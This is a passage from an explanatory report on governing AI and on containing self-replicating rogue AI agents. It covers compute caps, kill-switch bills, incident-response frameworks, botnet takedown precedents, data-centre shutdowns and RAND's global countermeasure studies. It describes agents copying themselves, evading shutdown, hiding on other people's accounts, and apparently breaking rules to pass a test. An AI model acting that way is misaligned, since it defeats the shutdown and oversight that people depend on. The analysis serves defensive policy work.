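Closed development also concentrates power. If only a few licensed companies may run the best models, those companies and the governments that license them gain influence over everyone else. Keep The Future Human admits that built-in safeguards do nothing to prevent this concentration of power, because it can result from permitted, profitable use. Aguirre argues that hardware limits leave room for public and decentralised AI below the caps. Many people could then build moderately capable systems, but they would still depend on whoever sets the caps.

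Secrecy also makes governments harder to hold to account. Bostrom notes that someone might publish a dangerous discovery because they believe secret information shouldn't justify drastic measures, or because more people could then work on defences. The American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets in 1979, partly for the first reason, despite a legal challenge from the government. Voluntary restraint is also unreliable, because if many people can each decide to publish, whoever is most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

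A regulator who wrongly delays a release can allow it later, but cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. This favours delay when a model would add a dangerous new ability. It gives little reason to restrict a model that is no more capable than those already public, since people could still get the same dangerous abilities from the existing models. Repeatedly extending a delay would also protect the leading companies from competition.

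Nielsen raises the possibility of an AI danger tax, which could charge companies for harms from their models, including openly released ones. The tax would give developers a reason to consider harm to others without banning release. But open models can also greatly benefit people who never pay for them, and a fair tax would have to account for those benefits as well as the harms. It would also be hard to charge for a rare disaster before it happened.

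### What was law at the end of 2026

No law or treaty in force caps the computation used for training. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses computation thresholds. Aguirre objects that it restricts the deployment of AI in Europe without preventing anyone from developing superintelligence, and that it exempts military AI. A 2023 executive order in the United States briefly required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, before the government rescinded it. The United States also restricts exports of powerful AI chips to some countries, which slows those countries down but doesn't limit what anyone does with chips within the United States.

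| Control | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thresholds in EU law that trigger duties | Caps of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations |
| Chips | US export controls | Worldwide tracking, inspections, permission built into chips |
| Weights | Ordinary laws against theft and hacking | Licences that require proof of security |
| Open release | No general ban | Licences with no exemption for open weights |
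| Research | Secrecy rules for fields such as nuclear weapons | A ban on research that advances towards superintelligence |

American policy on openness had moved in the other direction. AI Frontiers reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source development, and that OpenAI released an open-weight model the following month. Scher and colleagues accept that governments won't adopt their full agreement at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, and adding the caps and inspections as political support grows.

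## Stopping agents that have already spread

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents by switching off the model they all depended on. Copies of an open-weight model running on machines that nobody has listed would have "no centralized point to shut off", as Anthropic says of replicators on household devices in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The machines would also be in many countries, and no court or police force has authority in all of them. John Thickstun thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon, but in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) he imagines people shutting a model down in one place while it keeps "popping up over in Russia", where they can't reach it.

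Nobody knows how likely such an outbreak is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the chance is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

### The cost of a missed copy

A single sweep that removes most of the copies only delays the spread. The table shows how long the delay lasts for a population of a million copies that doubles every three days, assuming agents can take over cleaned machines again.

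| Share of copies removed | Copies left | Time until there are a million again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 10 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 30 days |
| All but one | 1 | 60 days |

A single surviving copy might die out by chance, but a thousand almost certainly would not. To end the outbreak, defenders have to bring the average number of successors per copy below one. They can limit how often each copy replicates, remove copies faster, or reduce the number of machines an agent can use.

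The effects of different kinds of moderate measures multiply. Suppose each copy makes 1.2 new copies a day and lasts five days, which gives a reproduction number of 6. Halving the copying rate lowers it to 3, so the population still grows. If defenders also halve how long each copy lasts and the number of usable machines, the reproduction number falls to 0.75 and the population dies out.

Protection works much less well when it is uneven. If the owners of half the machines secure them completely and the other owners do nothing, half of the agents' attempts still succeed. The reproduction number is then 3, so the outbreak continues on the unprotected machines.

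### A plan for responding

Most work on AI safety concerns prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what to do after prevention has failed. It covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so all the useful work has to happen beforehand. Gruetzemacher wants engineers to look for such cases in advance and make changes so that recovery would be possible, even if extremely costly. For example, robots could stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their permission to run, and power stations could keep a physical shut-off that can't be bypassed over a network.

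He divides the extremely harmful cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape control, but many agents might, for example, compete so quickly for money or electricity that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene. He recommends circuit breakers for these cases, which are automatic cut-offs like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. They separate the systems, give people time to investigate, and are easy to reset. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what people do. Officials then need a series of increasingly severe measures, and they should keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

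Both kinds of response come in three classes, which depend on how much disruption the incident justifies.

| Class | Disruption it justifies | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international action |
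| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse |

An outbreak is closest to what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, a population of replicating agents on cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent is fairly unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate. Class 1 measures are weakest against a swarm because they work only if authorities can reach the infrastructure the agents depend on. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that authorities may not be able to do this when the agents are spread over consumer devices.

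His rule for choosing a class of measures also works poorly for an outbreak. He suggests that officials should use a class once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. If the population doubles every three days, damage could grow from a tenth of that level to the full level in only ten days, and by then there would be ten times as many copies to remove. Officials would have to act on the damage they expect, with much less certainty that they were right.

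The distinction between accidental and adversarial cases may be hard to apply in time. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke rules in July, but they did so to pass a test, and it is unclear from the framework how responders would classify that. If agents can copy themselves, a quick reset is dangerous in either case, since any surviving copy can spread again.

Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, threat neutralisation, between containing the agents and restoring normal service, to eliminate the agents that have only been confined. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware. He thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has been close to existential. He also wants countries to prepare supplies of food, medicine and electricity for a long shutdown, because leaders are more likely to order the response if they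 expect people to survive it.

The framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify that it was real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it does not adequately address cooperation between countries. All three would be especially difficult in an outbreak on unlisted machines.

### Patching, cut-offs and customer checks

Patching, or fixing the software flaws that let an intruder in, reduces the number of machines an agent can use. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* reports that many destructive worms relied on flaws that already had fixes, sometimes for months. Smart devices get fixes less often than phones or laptops. Gulf News reports that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, but that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to do so. Neglected machines like these could sustain an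 outbreak even if everyone else were careful.

A company that runs models for customers can stop all the agents that depend on its model at once by withdrawing their access, wherever their other software is running. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August 2026, saying that emergency controls may need to cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models, because ending an agent's own processes may not be enough. Even a complete cut-off doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment instruction to a bank.

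American legislators Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports.

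Such a law would cover models on a developer's own servers but would have little effect on an open-weight model that strangers had already downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Switching off a model could also halt work overnight at businesses that depend on it. Small firms would suffer most because they tend to rely on a single model.

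Cloud companies can limit the machines agents can use by checking who rents them. An agent will find it harder to pose as a customer if customers must prove their identity and source of money, and a company that knows its customers can close a suspicious account quickly. Anthony Aguirre warns in Gulf News that an agent might pay for its own computing, or run on an account without the owner's knowledge. Identity checks would catch some agents that pay for themselves but few that use other people's accounts, because catching those depends on the owner noticing unexplained use.

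### Defensive AI

Speed is the main reason to use AI in defence. An agent that sets up a copy in under an hour can have several generations running before a human security team has organised a response. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can deal with the harmful use of models that are already free to download.

Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that existing methods such as attack detection still work but have to cope with faster attacks. He considers a universal off switch "near impossible" and advises organisations to control their own agents and keep everyone else's out. If enough organisations did this, copies would last less time and spread to fewer machines, and nobody would need a complete list of infected machines.

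Owners can authorise defensive software only on their own machines. An AI system that entered a stranger's television box to delete an agent would usually break the same laws the agent's creator broke. Cleaning machines whose owners are absent or indifferent requires police powers, a court order, or help from an internet provider.

### What botnet takedowns achieved

Governments and companies have been removing malicious software from other people's computers for years, with mixed results. Many botnets take orders from servers that criminals control, so a takedown usually begins with seizing those servers. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. In April the police used them to delete Emotet from infected computers. Emotet was active again in November.

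Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, shows how slowly infections disappear when computer owners have to remove them. In 2009 an industry group cut the worm off from its controllers by taking over the web addresses it used to receive orders. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected.

The computers still infected with Conficker did little harm because nobody was directing them. In that sense the takedown succeeded, even though it was far from complete. A self-directed agent doesn't need orders, so if a million copies were left on machines that could run them, they would all keep working. A takedown of such agents would therefore have to be much more complete than Conficker's was.

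Mirai is a more encouraging case, because quarantine by internet providers left only 8 per cent of its infections after two weeks. But Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removed it. An agent that could survive a restart would probably last longer. If 8 per cent of two million devices stayed infected, the remaining 160,000 could grow back to two million in about 11 days at the doubling time in the table.

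Quarantine therefore helps most when it is continuous and shortens every new infection. The police operation against Emotet happened once, and its effect lasted until the criminals rebuilt. Defenders against self-copying agents would need both continuous quarantine and takedowns like this one, because seizing a central server does not affect a copy that plans for itself.

### Cutting power to a data centre

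*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if agents were running in a known building in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly enough.

In one scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer controls neither the adapted version nor the machines, and the firm sees only false records, so someone else has to order the shutdown.

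Colgan and colleagues put the available responses in order, from the most precise to the least:

1. The developer or the firm using the model detects the problem.
2. They disconnect the agent or cancel its passwords and other credentials.
3. The developer shuts the model down.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect it.
6. A utility or the government cuts its grid power.

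The third step fails once copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control. The fourth works only if the operator can be reached and is willing to act. If the operator refuses, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Even the last step may fail, because data centres have their own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

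The analysis covers agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down data centres is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. Models can also run in many more places than they can be trained, including smaller sites that an official looking for the largest data centres would miss. In an outbreak, shutting down a data centre would mainly remove some of the best machines. That could slow the planning and skilled work of the agents using them, but the other agents would keep running.

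They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can expose disagreements among advisers, but it doesn't test whether an order to cut the power would work.

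### RAND's assessment of worldwide measures

RAND has also studied what the United States could do alone, at short notice, to counter a rogue AI worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes the worst case, a widely distributed AI that threatens the survival of the government or humanity. He considers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, an internet shutdown, and AI tools designed to fight the rogue AI.

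A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The effect on computers is highly uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power grids could suffer more, which would endanger everyone who depends on them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable way to stop the agents.

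An internet shutdown would stop agents from sending copies of themselves to new machines and from coordinating with each other. But the internet has no central point that one government could turn off, and most of the largest companies that carry its traffic are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. If those servers were shut down, stored copies of their records would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names.

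Physically disconnecting networks is also difficult because there are so many connections to cut. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks the rest could take other routes. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would also lose connections they rely on.

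Even a complete shutdown of the internet would not remove existing copies. If people continued to clean machines at the rate measured when Mirai-infected devices were quarantined, a million copies would take about 76 days to fall to one. At the slower rate measured when nobody notified the owners, it would take 144 days. Cleaning would probably be slower than either, because people would have to organise it without the internet.

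The AI tools would do less damage. One would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer AI would have an advantage if governments gave it whole data centres while the rogue AI had only stolen machines. But it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

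Welchia, a worm released in 2003, is a small precedent for this danger. It deleted the harmful Blaster worm and tried to install the missing fix, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

Vermeer finds the AI tools relatively more promising than the other options, though highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to neutralise a rogue AI after other measures had contained it, because the tools can't immediately cut off what it needs to operate. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He therefore puts more weight on prevention and on agreements made before a crisis, which would let countries coordinate local measures.

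His study leaves out those local measures, so it doesn't show that a smaller outbreak couldn't be stopped. For agents no more capable than those in the 2026 tests, the worldwide options would almost certainly do far more harm than the agents.

### Whether a determined world could finish the job

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether agents of roughly human ability could be stopped once they had spread. Such agents would be far more capable than the small models on television boxes but much less capable than the AI in RAND's worst case. Optimists argue that they couldn't be both productive and hidden, because they would need a great deal of computing power and would leave more traces the more work they did. Crime might bring them money, but they would still have to spend it with businesses that governments can regulate.

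Others reply that the world already contains enormous numbers of untracked AI chips and gaming cards. One participant in the debate reported renting three servers, each with eight H100 chips, without any identity check. Even if the United States and its allies bought or confiscated such chips, other countries might keep looser rules to attract business. Even well-resourced police forces and armies have found it very difficult to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups completely. Agents working in many small, separate groups might be equally hard to eliminate.

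The main advocate of this second side expects governments to be able to keep rogue agents away from most of the world's chips, and doubts that the agents could compete with well-equipped companies. The agents' position would also get worse over time, because governments could track new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find old ones. If agents held 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power and gained no more, while the total doubled every nine months, their share would fall to about 0.06 per cent in three years. Some of their chips would also break down.

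That squeeze works only if the controls cover nearly all new chips and defenders use the growing supply. It reduces the agents' share of chips, but not necessarily what they can do. Agents could switch to better open-weight models as developers released them, and so do more each year with the same old chips.

The optimists could therefore be right that a determined world would keep the population of agents small, while their critics are right that it could not remove every copy. A few thousand agents running on old chips would struggle to defeat defenders with millions of newer chips, but even one agent would be dangerous if it could help somebody make a pandemic virus.
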